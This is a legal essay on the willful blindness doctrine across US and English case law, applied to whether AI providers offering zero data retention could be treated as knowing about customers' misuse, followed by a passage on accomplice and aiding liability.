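Writing for the majority in *United States v. Jewell*, Browning (1976) argued that people who deliberately stay ignorant are as blameworthy as people who know, and that in everyday speech people "know" many things of which they aren't absolutely certain. He also worried that if the law required certainty, drug traffickers would take full advantage of it, since many couriers can truthfully testify that they never knew for sure what they were carrying.

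Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, dissented. He pointed out that wanting to avoid the truth can be innocent. For example, a child whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package in Mexico may decide to take it home without learning what is inside. Kennedy thought the trial judge should have told the jury that it could convict Jewell only if he was aware of a high probability of drugs and didn't actually believe there were none. Browning agreed that a better instruction would have included both points, but thought the jury would have understood them anyway. They disagreed more deeply about whether judges may accept any substitute for knowledge when Congress has written "knowingly."

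### The Model Penal Code's rule

Kennedy took both missing points from section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*. Under that section, a person knows that a fact exists if he is aware of a high probability that it does, "unless he actually believes that it does not exist." A driver who actually believed Ray's car was clean would go free, even if any reasonable person would have searched it. The Code gives no number for "high probability." Browning borrowed a stricter description from the English scholar Glanville Williams, who limited willful blindness to cases where one can almost say that the defendant actually knew.

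The section doesn't require any effort to avoid the truth. Someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists and carries on counts as knowing it, so the section is more a definition of knowledge than a rule about blindness. The drafters also limited it to existing facts and excluded the future results of a person's conduct. It could cover a gun dealer's awareness that a buyer is using a false name, but not the dealer's guess that someone will later get shot.

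States can adopt the section or leave it out. The Delaware Code's *Knowledge of high probability* (2025) repeats it almost word for word. Missouri's legislature borrowed other definitions from the Model Penal Code but not this one, so the state had to prove actual knowledge in a 1984 case against a nightclub owner who had employed a 16-year-old dancer. A Missouri appeals court threw out the conviction because the state hadn't proved that the owner actually knew the girl was under 17. The Ninth Circuit's *Deliberate Ignorance*, its current model jury instruction, combines Kennedy's two points with a requirement that the defendant deliberately avoided the truth. Under the instruction, jurors may not convict someone who was merely careless or foolish.

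### The copied deep fryer

The Supreme Court's definition comes from a patent dispute. The French company SEB invented a deep fryer that stayed cool on the outside and patented it in the US in 1991. In 1997, the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, to supply fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except the cosmetic features. SEB had made that fryer for a foreign market, so it carried no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, but didn't tell him that the design was a copy. The lawyer didn't find SEB's patent, and he wrote a letter saying that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found.

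SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing other companies to infringe its patent. Pentalpha replied that it hadn't known about the patent until April 1998, when Sunbeam told it that SEB had gone to court. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, ruled against Pentalpha on the ground that it had deliberately disregarded a known risk that SEB had a patent.

Eight of the nine justices also ruled for SEB, but they applied a stricter test. *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (Alito, 2011) held that inducing infringement requires knowledge, and that willful blindness can meet this requirement. To be willfully blind, a defendant must personally believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate action to avoid learning of it.

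Recklessness requires less than willful blindness on both parts of the test. The risk must be substantial but not highly probable, so a one-in-ten chance that a patent exists might be enough. A company can also be reckless just by going ahead despite the risk, without doing anything to stay ignorant. A negligent company is even further from willful blindness because it never noticed the risk and so had nothing to avoid. The Federal Circuit's test was too weak in the same two ways as recklessness, since any "known risk" was enough and the company only had to be indifferent to it.

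Pentalpha lost even under the stricter test. It had researched the market and knew that SEB's fryer was good enough to copy. Its president, John Sham, was named as an inventor on many US patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually carry no US patent markings. Most damaging, Pentalpha had not told its lawyer that its fryer was copied from SEB's. Alito could think of no motive for this except to prepare a claim of "plausible deniability." So the "deliberate action" in the Court's leading case was partly a failure to disclose. It was deliberate because Pentalpha had ordered a patent search and then withheld the fact most likely to make it succeed.

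Kennedy dissented again, this time alone. He objected that a company may think infringement highly probable and still conclude that there is none. The Model Penal Code expressly protects a person who reaches that conclusion, but the Court's two-part test doesn't. He also complained that the Court seemed to endorse the willful blindness doctrine for every federal crime that requires knowledge, in a civil case and without hearing from criminal defense lawyers. He doubted that the Court needed the doctrine here, because a jury might have inferred from the same facts that Pentalpha actually knew.

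### Blind-eye knowledge in England

English lawyers often call the idea blind-eye knowledge, after Admiral Nelson, who supposedly put a telescope to his blind eye at the Battle of Copenhagen to avoid seeing a signal to withdraw. In *The Star Sea* (2001), insurers refused to pay for a ship damaged by fire, arguing that its owners had turned a blind eye to its poor condition. The House of Lords, then the highest UK court, ruled for the owners. Lord Scott wrote that blind-eye knowledge requires a suspicion that certain facts exist and a deliberate decision not to confirm them. The suspicion has to be firmly grounded and about specific facts, so even a very careless failure to ask questions isn't enough.

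The English test may be slightly easier to meet than the Supreme Court's, because a firm suspicion could be weaker than a belief in a high probability, and deciding not to ask may be enough without any further step. The two tests would probably lead to the same result in most cases.

| Version | What the person must think | What the person must do to stay ignorant |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to Jewell's jury | Not stated | Have a conscious purpose to avoid the truth, which must be the only reason for the ignorance |
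| Model Penal Code | Be aware of a high probability, without actually believing the opposite | Nothing |
| *Global-Tech* | Believe that the fact is highly probable | Take deliberate action to avoid learning it |
| *The Star Sea* | Have a firmly grounded suspicion of specific facts | Decide deliberately not to confirm it |

### Aimster and encryption

Jewell had one car to check and Pentalpha had one design, but an online service may have millions of users. Its operators may be certain that some users break the law but not know which users do. They then have what is called general knowledge, but not specific knowledge, which is knowing that a particular user breaks the law.

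Aimster was a free service that let people swap files through instant messaging. Its server matched people who wanted a song with people who had it, but the song went directly from one user's computer to another's. Its software encrypted everything users sent. When record companies sued, Aimster's owner, John Deep, argued that the encryption prevented him from knowing which songs people were copying. He said he therefore lacked the knowledge required for contributory infringement, which roughly means helping other people infringe copyright.

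The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld an order shutting Aimster down until trial. Posner (2003), in *In re Aimster*, compared Deep to a drug trafficker who sometimes pretended to work under the hood of his car during deliveries so that he could deny knowing about them. Posner wrote that Deep surely strongly suspected his users were infringing copyright, and that he couldn't escape liability by using encryption to avoid finding out.

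Posner wrote that encryption benefits society by protecting privacy, and that a company doesn't become liable merely by offering encrypted messages that some people misuse. But other evidence counted against Aimster. Every example in its file-sharing tutorial was copyrighted music, and for $4.95 a month, members could download any of the 40 most popular songs with a single click. Posner explained that a shop that sells slinky dresses isn't guilty of aiding prostitution just because some of its customers are prostitutes, but a massage parlor that sells only sex is. On the evidence, Aimster was much closer to the massage parlor.

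Aimster could have answered by showing that people also used it lawfully, or that encryption added something valuable to the service, but it produced no evidence of either. Posner noted that Aimster's encryption had made such evidence harder to find and called this a "self-inflicted wound." A service that can't see what its users do may therefore have trouble proving that most of them use it lawfully.

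The decision has limits as a precedent. The court was predicting who would win at trial, and Posner accepted strong suspicion as enough, but *Global-Tech* later required belief in a high probability. The Supreme Court also narrowed contributory liability for copyright infringement in *Cox v. Sony* (2026).

### eBay and the fake Tiffany jewelry

The jeweler Tiffany sued eBay because people were using the auction site to sell counterfeit Tiffany silver. In surveys in 2004 and 2005, Tiffany bought supposed Tiffany goods on eBay and found that about three-quarters were fake. The trial judge thought the surveys had serious flaws, but accepted that a significant portion of the "Tiffany" silver on the site was counterfeit and that eBay knew there was a problem. eBay also profited from the counterfeits, and one manager estimated that it earned $4.1 million in about four years from all jewelry and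 watch listings with "Tiffany" in the title.

eBay never handled the goods, though, and at any time it had about 100 million listings. It spent up to $20 million a year on making the site safer and had more than 200 employees who worked only on infringement. When Tiffany reported a listing, eBay took it down within a day, usually within 12 hours. It also suspended repeat offenders.

In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, ruled that eBay was not liable for contributory trademark infringement. Under an earlier Supreme Court decision, a company is liable if it keeps supplying "one whom it knows or has reason to know" is infringing a trademark. The judges read "one whom" as referring to particular sellers, so general knowledge that fakes were sold on eBay wasn't enough. Tiffany's surveys and letters hadn't identified the sellers offering fakes,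 and eBay had acted against those it learned about.

The court added that eBay could have been liable if it had suspected counterfeits and deliberately shielded itself from discovering the listings or the people behind them. The trial judge had found that eBay did not do this, and the appeals court accepted that finding. eBay's large spending on enforcement helped it a great deal, so the case offers little guidance about a company that knows as much as eBay did and makes no effort to enforce.

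A company that avoids learning who the culprits are can still be held liable. In *Omega v. 375 Canal* (2021), a landlord on Canal Street in Manhattan argued that the watchmaker Omega had to identify a specific infringer to whom the landlord had kept renting space. The Second Circuit disagreed, because a landlord can be willfully blind to the identity of the counterfeiters on its property. K&L Gates' *Manufacturers Must Not be Blind to Their Rights Against Counterfeiters* presents the decision as reaffirming the standard in *Tiffany*.

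### YouTube's founders and the missing duty to monitor

Viacom, which owned several television channels, and other copyright owners sued YouTube over about 79,000 clips that had appeared on the site between 2005 and 2008. YouTube relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The act protects a company that stores material for its users if the company doesn't know of infringing material or of facts that make the infringement obvious, or if it promptly removes such material once it does know. Companies don't have to monitor their services to keep this protection.

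YouTube had extensive general knowledge of infringement on its site. Credit Suisse, advising Google on its purchase of the company, estimated that more than 60% of the content was premium copyrighted material and that the owners had authorized only 10% of that. On those figures, at least 54% of YouTube's content was unauthorized. But the Second Circuit held in *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012) that such estimates couldn't establish knowledge by themselves. The act requires a company to remove "the material," and it can do this only if it knows which material to remove.

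YouTube's emails were more damaging to its case. In 2005 one founder wanted to take down some Bud Light commercials, and another replied that "another week or two can't hurt." A third wrote that he liked a CNN clip of the space shuttle and that they could remove it once the company was bigger. In 2006 he listed well-known shows that were still on the site and described such content as "blatantly illegal." The court held that a jury could find from messages like these that YouTube knew of specific infringements. It sent the case back, partly because nobody had established whether those clips were part of the lawsuit.

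The court also decided that willful blindness can apply even when the law imposes no duty to monitor, though the absence of that duty limits the doctrine. YouTube didn't have to search its site for clips it knew nothing about. But if its managers were aware of a high probability that a particular clip was infringing and consciously avoided checking, a court could treat them as if they had known.

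The trial judge ruled for YouTube again in April 2013. vLex's *Federal District Court Upholds DMCA Safe Harbor For Youtube* reports that he found that being generally aware of infringement and having no program to look for it did not together amount to willful blindness. Viacom appealed again, but the parties settled in 2014 before the appeals court ruled.

These results are a little odd if "high probability" is taken literally. When 54% of a site's content is unauthorized, a clip chosen at random is more likely than not to be unauthorized. If Tiffany's surveys had been sound, the chance of a fake would have been about three in four. The courts still didn't treat a percentage for the whole site as knowledge about each item on it. The suspicion had to concern something narrower, such as a clip, a seller or, in the landlord's case, one building. This makes practical sense, because a company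 that removed everything with a 54% chance of being unlawful would also remove a lot of lawful material.

### Phantom Secure

Phantom Secure, a Canadian company, sold modified BlackBerry phones for thousands of dollars per subscription. According to the US Department of Justice, it removed the cameras, microphones and GPS, sent encrypted messages through servers in places such as Panama and Hong Kong, and erased phones remotely if police seized them. Its chief executive, Vincent Ramos, pleaded guilty in 2018, and in 2019 a federal judge in San Diego sentenced him to nine years in prison. He pleaded guilty to a racketeering conspiracy that involved helping drug traffickers, although criminal cases about services designed to resist inspection can look as if they punish the design.

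Most of these design features have lawful uses. Many employers can erase a lost work phone remotely, and the messaging app Signal encrypts messages and keeps very little information about its users. A journalist with a vulnerable source might want all the features that Phantom Secure sold.

The evidence about what Ramos knew was much stronger. He told undercover agents posing as drug traffickers that the company had made the phones "specifically for this." In a message that prosecutors quoted, he celebrated new business and named the Sinaloa cartel. He knew who some of his customers were and wanted more of them, so he wasn't being willfully blind. The erasing of seized phones is also partly evidence of knowledge. The feature itself is neutral, but an employee who erases a phone after hearing that police have taken it from a suspected trafficker has learned something about that customer.

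Ramos pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide whether the design alone was enough to convict him. His case is weak evidence that building a service without records is a crime. It is better evidence that prosecutors can use such a design to explain how a scheme worked once they have proved what the operators knew.

### Is willful ignorance as bad as knowledge?

Browning's moral argument was that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge. Scholars call this the equal culpability thesis, and many doubt that it is always true. In his *Global-Tech* dissent, Kennedy compared a criminal defense lawyer who knowingly helps a client lie in court with one who avoids learning whether the client's story is a lie, and he didn't think it was obvious that the two were equally guilty. He cited work by David Luban and by Deborah Hellman, who argues that some people have good reasons for staying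 ignorant.

In *Contrived Ignorance* (1999), Luban, a legal philosopher at Georgetown University, distinguished between types of people who avoid the truth. The one he called the fox has already decided to do wrong and arranges his ignorance as a defense, as Pentalpha seems to have done. Luban thought the fox deserved no gentler treatment than someone who knows, and perhaps harsher treatment, since he also plans to cheat the courts. The ostrich just doesn't want to face an unpleasant truth. Her guilt depends on what she would have done if she had looked. If she would have gone ahead anyway, she is about as guilty as someone who knew, but if she would have stopped, her fault is closer to recklessness.

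Suppose two drivers accept Ray's $100 and neither looks into the empty space in the trunk. One would have driven the car even if he had seen the marijuana, while the other would have refused. Luban's approach would blame the first driver more, which seems right. But a jury would find it very hard to tell them apart, because both would swear they would have refused.

Alexander Sarch, a legal philosopher who wrote *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), puts less weight on what people would have done. He starts from the duty to inform oneself reasonably before doing something that may harm others. Someone who suspects wrongdoing and carries on is already reckless. Breaching the duty to find out adds to the blame, and a serious enough breach can make that person as blameworthy as someone who knew. Sarch thinks courts should treat willful ignorance as knowledge only in those cases. Both drivers would then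 be in a similar position, because each could have checked the space in seconds and had strong reasons to do so. A driver would be less to blame for not looking if Ray had threatened them with a gun for asking questions.

Sarch's account is easier to use in court, since a jury can judge how simple a check would have been and how much harm was at stake. But it depends heavily on how far the duty to find out extends, which is hard to settle for a company with millions of customers. Congress let companies like YouTube keep their protection from copyright liability without monitoring, but that decision was about copyright. The moral duty may be much stronger when the risk is a weapon rather than a pirated television show.

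## Is declining to keep records willful blindness?

Declining to keep records is usually not willful blindness, at least under the American test, which requires that a defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoid confirming it. A company that sells zero data retention (ZDR) to thousands of businesses rarely believes that any particular one is probably misusing the service, but a credible warning about a named account can change that. No court appears to have decided whether ZDR is willful blindness, so this answer relies on cases about counterfeit watches, file sharing and drug couriers.

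There is also little legal writing on this point. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), which covers sexual images of children that users make with AI, found that earlier work had not focused on what developers and providers might be liable for. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for criminal lawyers, says it is uncertain how prosecutors and courts will respond to generative AI. Florida's criminal inquiry into OpenAI may eventually produce some guidance, although it concerns threats of violence, not retention settings. The law firm Jones Walker writes that the analysis in that inquiry could depend on willful blindness or conscious disregard of known dangers.

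### Ten misusers among 10,000 customers

Suppose a provider has 10,000 ZDR customers and believes that each independently has a 0.1% chance of misusing the service. The chance that none of them does is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. The provider can therefore be about 99.995% sure that it is serving at least one misuser, and its best guess is ten, but the chance that any particular customer is a misuser is still 0.1%.

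Legally, the second number is mostly what matters, because a claim that the provider helped someone commit fraud is about a particular fraud. In *Tiffany (NJ) Inc. v. eBay Inc.* (2010), the Second Circuit required "some contemporary knowledge of which particular listings are infringing". Tiffany had proposed that eBay presume anyone selling five or more Tiffany items was selling fakes. The judges agreed with the trial court that this presumption had no factual basis. Presuming that a customer is doing something wrong because it asked for ZDR would be similar, and in this example it would be wrong 999 times in 1,000.

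The second half of the test is also a problem, because the provider would have to examine all 10,000 customers to find the ten misusers, and declining to do that is hard to describe as avoiding a fact about a particular customer. In the Canal Street watch case, the trial judge told jurors that the landlord had no duty to seek out counterfeits, and the Second Circuit approved that instruction in *Omega SA et al. v. 375 Canal, LLC* (2021).

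English law would probably give the same answer, since blind-eye knowledge requires a suspicion about specific facts. German law seems to make a similar distinction for claims about personality rights and copyright. Feng argues in *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs* that an AI provider's duties in these cases depend crucially on whether it knows of the specific infringement.

Most of these cases are about brands and songs, and a court might be less patient if the ten customers were trying to make a weapon. *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (Sarch, 2017) leaves open whether a lower probability should suffice when the potential harm is greater. Even so, it would be hard to call 0.1% a high probability.

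### What a warning changes

Now suppose that a bank's fraud team writes to the provider. The letter names one customer, encloses phishing emails, and gives an account number that police found on a seized computer. In a given year, one misuser in ten and one honest customer in 100,000 might be named in a letter with evidence this strong. With ten misusers and 9,990 honest customers, the provider should expect one accurate letter a year and one mistaken letter about every ten years. The letter therefore raises the chance that the named customer is a misuser from 0.1% to about 91%.

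Alerts can have the same effect more slowly. Suppose that in any month, severe alerts appear on half of the misusers' accounts and 1% of the honest ones:

| Consecutive months with a severe alert | Misusers expected | Honest customers expected | Chance that the account belongs to a misuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 71% |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.01 | 99% |

As in the example of ten flags, this works only if the alerts are independent. If the customer tests other companies' security for a living, the provider's managers could truthfully say that they learned little from three alerts.

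The arithmetic is also only evidence, because the *Global-Tech* test depends on what people at the provider actually believed, and people don't form beliefs from alerts they haven't read. Courts have sometimes let jurors add together what different employees of a company knew. *Operational Agency* (2026) quotes a 1987 decision that approved this because corporations compartmentalize knowledge. Counting an unread alert as the company's own belief would go further. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes that courts adopt something close to that, a score for how readily an organization could establish a fact with its existing systems.

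According to *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (2026), a father whose son took his own life says in a suit against Google that the company had flagged his son's Gemini account 38 times in five weeks. The case involves a consumer chatbot, not a business customer's crimes, but that many flags would be powerful evidence in either setting.

The provider's response to the warning matters most. In the Canal Street case, police arrested a man for selling a fake Omega watch in the building in December 2010. Omega's lawyers wrote to one of the building's owners in September 2011. The landlord answered that its tenant had removed the seller, but there was evidence that this didn't happen until 2012. In the meantime the landlord posted no warning signs, carried out no inspections and didn't search for hidden compartments, although it had promised the city in 2009 to dismantle hidden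 storage. In May 2012 an investigator bought another fake there. The jury awarded Omega $1.1 million.

The Second Circuit wrote that a defendant who makes genuine efforts to stop counterfeiting will normally escape liability even if some of it continues, while one who does little or nothing may be liable. It was applying trademark law, where "reason to know" is enough, so a provider facing a stricter test would be harder to hold liable. But if a manager read the bank's letter, believed it, and told the abuse team to stop forwarding alerts about the account because the customer spends $2 million a year, that would very likely satisfy both parts of the *Global-Tech* test.

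Vague warnings do much less to show willful blindness. The Department of Justice charged FedEx in 2014 with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies, after federal agencies and Congress had warned the company several times. It dropped the case four days into the trial without giving a reason. Just Security points out that the judge had, shortly before, asked to hear from two federal drug agents who dealt with FedEx regularly and had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy.

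A provider may not be liable even when notices prove that it knew about misuse. The internet provider Cox received at least 163,148 notices of copyright infringement in two years and cut off 32 subscribers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. The Supreme Court still ruled 9–0 for Cox in March 2026 because Cox had neither induced infringement nor tailored its service to it, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Ochoa (2026) writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly abandoned the older rule that knowledge plus a material contribution is enough for liability. If so, Aimster's operator might win today even if a court still found willful blindness.

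### Five ways to arrange the records

The same warning can put two providers in quite different positions, depending on what each has kept and who receives its alerts.

| Arrangement | Provider suspects only that 0.1% of customers are misusers | Provider ignores a credible warning about one account |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retention, nobody reviews the records | Not willfully blind | Probably willfully blind |
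| ZDR with real-time classifiers | Not willfully blind | Possibly, depending on what it could still have checked |
| ZDR with no checks at all | Probably not, unless the service attracts mostly misusers | Probably willfully blind |
| Customer-held logs, alerts go to the provider | Not willfully blind | Possibly, or it may simply know |
| Customer-held logs, alerts go only to the customer | Probably not | Uncertain |

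The middle column is fairly well settled for trademark and copyright claims, but is inference for everything else. The right-hand column is all inference, strongest in the first row, where the facts most resemble those of decided cases.

With ordinary retention, the provider has the customer's last 30 days of prompts and could read them in an afternoon. The best comparison is a chief executive in *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (2019) who suspects his company is cheating on emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate, but he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters and never to raise the subject again. Sarch calls him willfully ignorant. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* would reach the same result, because its test is whether the firm deliberately skipped an easy check that would almost certainly have settled the question. So after a warning, a provider that keeps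 the prompts but doesn't read them is in a worse position than one with ZDR. It will look worse still if it lets the 30 days run out and the prompts are deleted unread.

With ZDR and real-time classifiers, the text is already gone when a warning arrives, so the provider has nothing to avoid reading. The provider also chose ZDR before it suspected this customer, while the test most naturally describes someone who forms a belief and then avoids confirming it. But the provider can still look up the account's classifier results where it keeps them, ask the customer for an explanation, and require storage of future requests. OpenAI's Safety Retention exists for roughly this purpose. Refusing to do any of these things would be a new decision, made after the provider had formed the belief that the test describes.

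It is less clear that refusing to keep records counts as "deliberate action". The court held Pentalpha's silence toward its lawyer against it, so an omission can be enough if its purpose is clear. An English court might not require deliberate action at all.

Every large provider's standard ZDR includes some checks, but anyone can run an open-weight model with none. A provider that does so has no scores that would give it reason to suspect a particular customer. Awkwardly, this means the provider that checks least also has the least suspicion to ignore.

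No case decides the point, but a court would probably not accept that result if the customers had chosen the service because it lacked checks. Suppose all ten misusers move to a no-checks option and only ten honest customers join them. Each customer's chance of being a misuser rises from 0.1% to 50%, and the provider can work this out without reading any customer's content. Courts refused to treat a 54% rate across YouTube as knowledge about each clip, but a group of 20 customers is more like the vendors in one building.

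When alerts reach the provider, as they do under OpenAI's PSP, it is hard to call the design an attempt to avoid knowledge. But the provider learns little from a category and a severity. "Cybersecurity, severe" could describe an attack or an authorized test, so the provider may believe that something is wrong without believing that a particular crime is under way. The obvious next step is to ask the customer for the records. A manager who doesn't ask because he fears what they would show is close to willful blindness.

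The last arrangement, in which the provider builds a detector but sends the results to someone else, is the hardest. When the customer is itself the suspect, the results go only to the party under suspicion. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* would treat structuring a system to avoid triggering a check as evidence of willful blindness, but here the check does run, and only its result bypasses the provider. After a warning, the provider could ask to see the alerts and draw conclusions from a refusal. EFS may belong in this row, depending on what Anthropic sees of its alerts.

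### Good reasons for not knowing

Deborah Hellman, a legal philosopher, argues in *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009) that people can be right to stay ignorant. In her two examples, a criminal defense lawyer suspects that a client is going to lie in court, and a doctor suspects that a patient is lying about her pain, but both choose not to press further. Hellman thinks each is justified. Clients and patients need to be able to trust the people who help them, while a drug courier who won't look in the trunk has no comparable reason. Hellman concludes that chosen ignorance is culpable only when the choice is itself unjustified.

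There are some good reasons for ZDR. The generative AI guide from the IARDC, which regulates lawyers in Illinois, calls ZDR the ideal retention setting and warns that tools without it may be inappropriate for sensitive personal information, especially without the client's informed consent. A provider that discards an Illinois law firm's prompts is therefore doing what the firm's regulator recommends.

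But a lawyer's duty of loyalty to a client comes from a role the legal system created, while a provider's promise not to look comes from a contract the provider wrote. If that promise were enough, any company could justify its ignorance by selling customers a promise not to look. The justification has to come from the duties customers owe their own patients and clients, so it is strong for a hospital and weak for an anonymous start-up that just prefers privacy.

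The justification also covers only the ignorance that the reason requires. Patient confidentiality is a good reason not to store doctors' notes, but it doesn't justify throwing away the bank's letter. Systems like PSP narrow the justification further, because a provider can now receive a warning without its staff reading the text. A provider that rejected every such system would need another reason, perhaps that the logs would be a second copy that thieves could steal.

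Simons (2022), in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, borrows Sarch's example of a drug company that decides not to study a danger to a few patients because the delay would keep the drug from many others. Even if the decision is wrong, it is nearly justified, so the company is less culpable than one that sells the drug knowing it will hurt those few. Offering plain ZDR to hospitals could be similar, at least until someone warns the provider about a particular hospital.

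Hellman's argument is not the law. *Global-Tech* makes no exception for people with good reasons to avoid knowledge, and courts have made only small ones. In a 2007 case, a driver said she first suspected that her car contained drugs when she was on a highway and couldn't safely stop. The Ninth Circuit accepted that a decision made under coercion or in an emergency isn't deliberate. Simons notes that the scope of this exclusion is unclear, but protecting confidentiality is not much like an emergency. A provider would probably do better to argue that it deletes prompts to protect its customers rather than to avoid learning of misuse.

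### When privacy also pays

A real company rarely has only one motive. Suppose investigators find three messages at a provider. A sales director writes that ZDR will win over hospitals. A lawyer writes that nobody can subpoena text the company doesn't have. A product manager writes that if the company never sees any fraud, nobody can blame it.

Under Hellman's approach, none of the messages matters, because the actor's actual motives are irrelevant. As Sarch quotes her, the question is "whether there are good reasons for the actor to choose blindness". This makes some sense, since deletion protects patients just as well when it is done for cynical reasons. But it also lets the product manager benefit from a reason he never cared about.

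Douglas Husak and Craig Callender take nearly the opposite view. Their definition of willful ignorance, which Simons quotes, requires a conscious desire to stay ignorant in order to avoid blame or liability. Several federal appeals courts have required something similar, that the defendant stayed ignorant in order to have a defense if prosecuted. Under that approach, the product manager's message would be very damaging and the sales director's nearly irrelevant. The instruction to Jewell's jury was more generous to defendants with mixed motives. It required that avoiding the truth be the only reason for the ignorance, so a sincere concern for privacy would have been enough to prevent a finding of willful ignorance.

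Profit doesn't excuse willful blindness, however. In 2013 the US Tax Court found a man liable for fraud because he had been willfully blind for the sake of "getting and keeping clients". Sarch uses the case to argue against Husak and Callender, since people can blind themselves for money without thinking about their legal defense. He also thinks Hellman's answer is incomplete, because an unjustified decision not to know may be blameworthy but still less serious than knowing.

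Because these tests conflict, the best evidence may be the step the provider took. Deleting prompts would make sense even for a provider with no legal worries, but forbidding employees to write down their suspicions about a customer would not, because it protects only the provider. The lawyer's message is ambiguous because avoiding demands for data can serve customers as well as the company. Customers also want there to be nothing to subpoena, as the order to preserve ChatGPT logs showed.

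### Should providers answer for what they designed away?

Many people will find this too lenient. A provider decides in advance for 10,000 customers at a time, with engineers and lawyers to help, and earns money from the result, while a courier decides once whether to open a trunk. The people who receive the phishing emails have no say in that decision. Posner also didn't accept Aimster's self-imposed ignorance as an excuse.

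In *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, Sarch (2017) makes a related complaint about lawyers and accountants, who have strong incentives not to discover their clients' frauds. He argues that existing doctrine can handle people who consciously try to stay ignorant, but that criminal law has too few tools against those who recklessly let their ignorance continue, and he proposes a new principle to fill the gap. A provider that goes years without looking for misuse, but never consciously decides to avoid the truth, would be an obvious candidate for this principle.

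*Operational Agency* goes further and would apply constructive knowledge, meaning what the law treats a company as knowing. It argues that a developer couldn't credibly call a harm unforeseeable if its AI system could have predicted it. The paper also describes training a model as "functionally a form of research" and would treat developers as knowing the risks that appear in the training data.

This argument is too broad to show that a provider knew of a crime. A model trained on a large part of the internet has processed text about almost every kind of wrongdoing, so the argument would give its developer constructive knowledge of almost every kind of misuse. That is still the 99.995% kind of knowledge, which doesn't identify a customer. Foreseeability fits better in a negligence claim, where the question is what a reasonable company would have done about a risk. Lawfare treats a company's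 failure to act on signs that a user is dangerous as a matter of negligence.

Courts also have reasons not to extend the criminal doctrine further. Simons accepts it in principle, but thinks courts should narrow it considerably or, better, stop using it until research shows that juries can apply it accurately and fairly. If deleting records counted as knowing whatever they would have revealed, providers would have to keep everything, and honest customers would be harmed when thieves stole the records.

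The critics are still right about a provider that runs no checks. Under the present test, it can escape a finding of willful blindness because it never learned enough to suspect anyone, and victims of misuse may find that hard to accept. Legislators could address this with a law like Minnesota's on environmental crimes, which lets prosecutors establish knowledge with evidence that a person took "affirmative steps to shield" themselves from relevant information. A version for AI providers could specify in advance which checks are enough and whether deleting a hospital's prompts counts as such a step.

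## When does serving a customer who does harm count as helping?

A provider can keep selling to a customer it knows is a criminal without being his accomplice. Aiding liability requires knowledge, or the willful blindness that can replace it, but the provider must also have contributed to the wrong in a way that the law treats as taking part in it. Between 2023 and 2026, the US Supreme Court made such participation harder to prove against companies that sell the same thing to everyone. Negligence depends instead on what the provider should have foreseen and done, so a provider that knew nothing about a customer can still be held liable.

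### What makes someone an accomplice

Section 2 of title 18 of the US Code lets courts punish anyone who aids or abets a federal crime as if he had committed it himself. Under the Supreme Court opinion reproduced by FindLaw (2025), the helper must do something that furthers the crime and must intend to make it easier to commit. The Court still uses Judge Learned Hand's 1938 formula, under which a helper takes part in a crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about." Hand wrote it in the case of Peoni, who had sold counterfeit bills to a man who resold them. Peoni knew the man might resell the bills but didn't care whether he did, so Hand's court held that Peoni wasn't an accomplice to the second buyer's crime.

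*Rosemond v. United States* (2014) is the leading modern case. During a marijuana sale, a buyer grabbed the drugs and ran, and one of the sellers fired a gun. It was disputed whether Justus Rosemond was the shooter. Prosecutors argued that even if he wasn't, he had aided the separate crime of using a gun in a drug deal. The Supreme Court thought his part in the deal was enough to count as helping, because the deal was part of that crime. But he also had to intend the whole crime, including the use of the gun, so prosecutors had to prove that he knew about the gun early enough to walk away.

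By the same reasoning, a provider that first learns of a fraud after the customer has finished it hasn't aided it. If the fraud is still going on, the provider can withdraw by closing the account.

In *Rosemond*, the Court treated full knowledge as intent for people who actively take part in a crime. It expressly left open the case of a gun shop owner who sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring how he will use the gun. A provider that keeps serving a known fraudster is in roughly that position, so *Rosemond* doesn't settle whether the provider is guilty.

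In English law, a person commits an offence under section 45 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 by doing something capable of assisting a crime while believing that the crime will be committed and that the act will assist it. The person doesn't have to want the crime to happen, but has a defence if the act was reasonable in the circumstances.

### The burglar's bookkeeper

Victims who want damages usually start from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington. Bernard Welch burgled houses at night and killed Michael Halberstam, a doctor who came home and surprised him. Halberstam's widow sued Linda Hamilton, who lived with Welch. Hamilton had never gone on a burglary, and Welch hadn't told her where the jewelry and antiques he sold came from. But she kept the books and typed the letters for the sales, and the couple grew rich with no other income. The court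 held her liable for the killing because she knew enough to realize that she was helping with some kind of property crime at night, and violence is a foreseeable risk of that.

The case set out three elements, which the same court restated in *Joshua Atchley, et al. v. AstraZeneca UK Limited, et al.* (Pillard, 2026). First, the person the defendant helps must commit a wrong that causes injury. Second, the defendant must be generally aware, while helping, that they are playing a role in something illegal or wrongful. Third, the defendant must knowingly and substantially assist the main wrong. Courts consider six factors to judge whether the help was substantial: the nature of the act, the amount of help, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relationship to the wrongdoer, the defendant's state of mind, and how long the help lasted.

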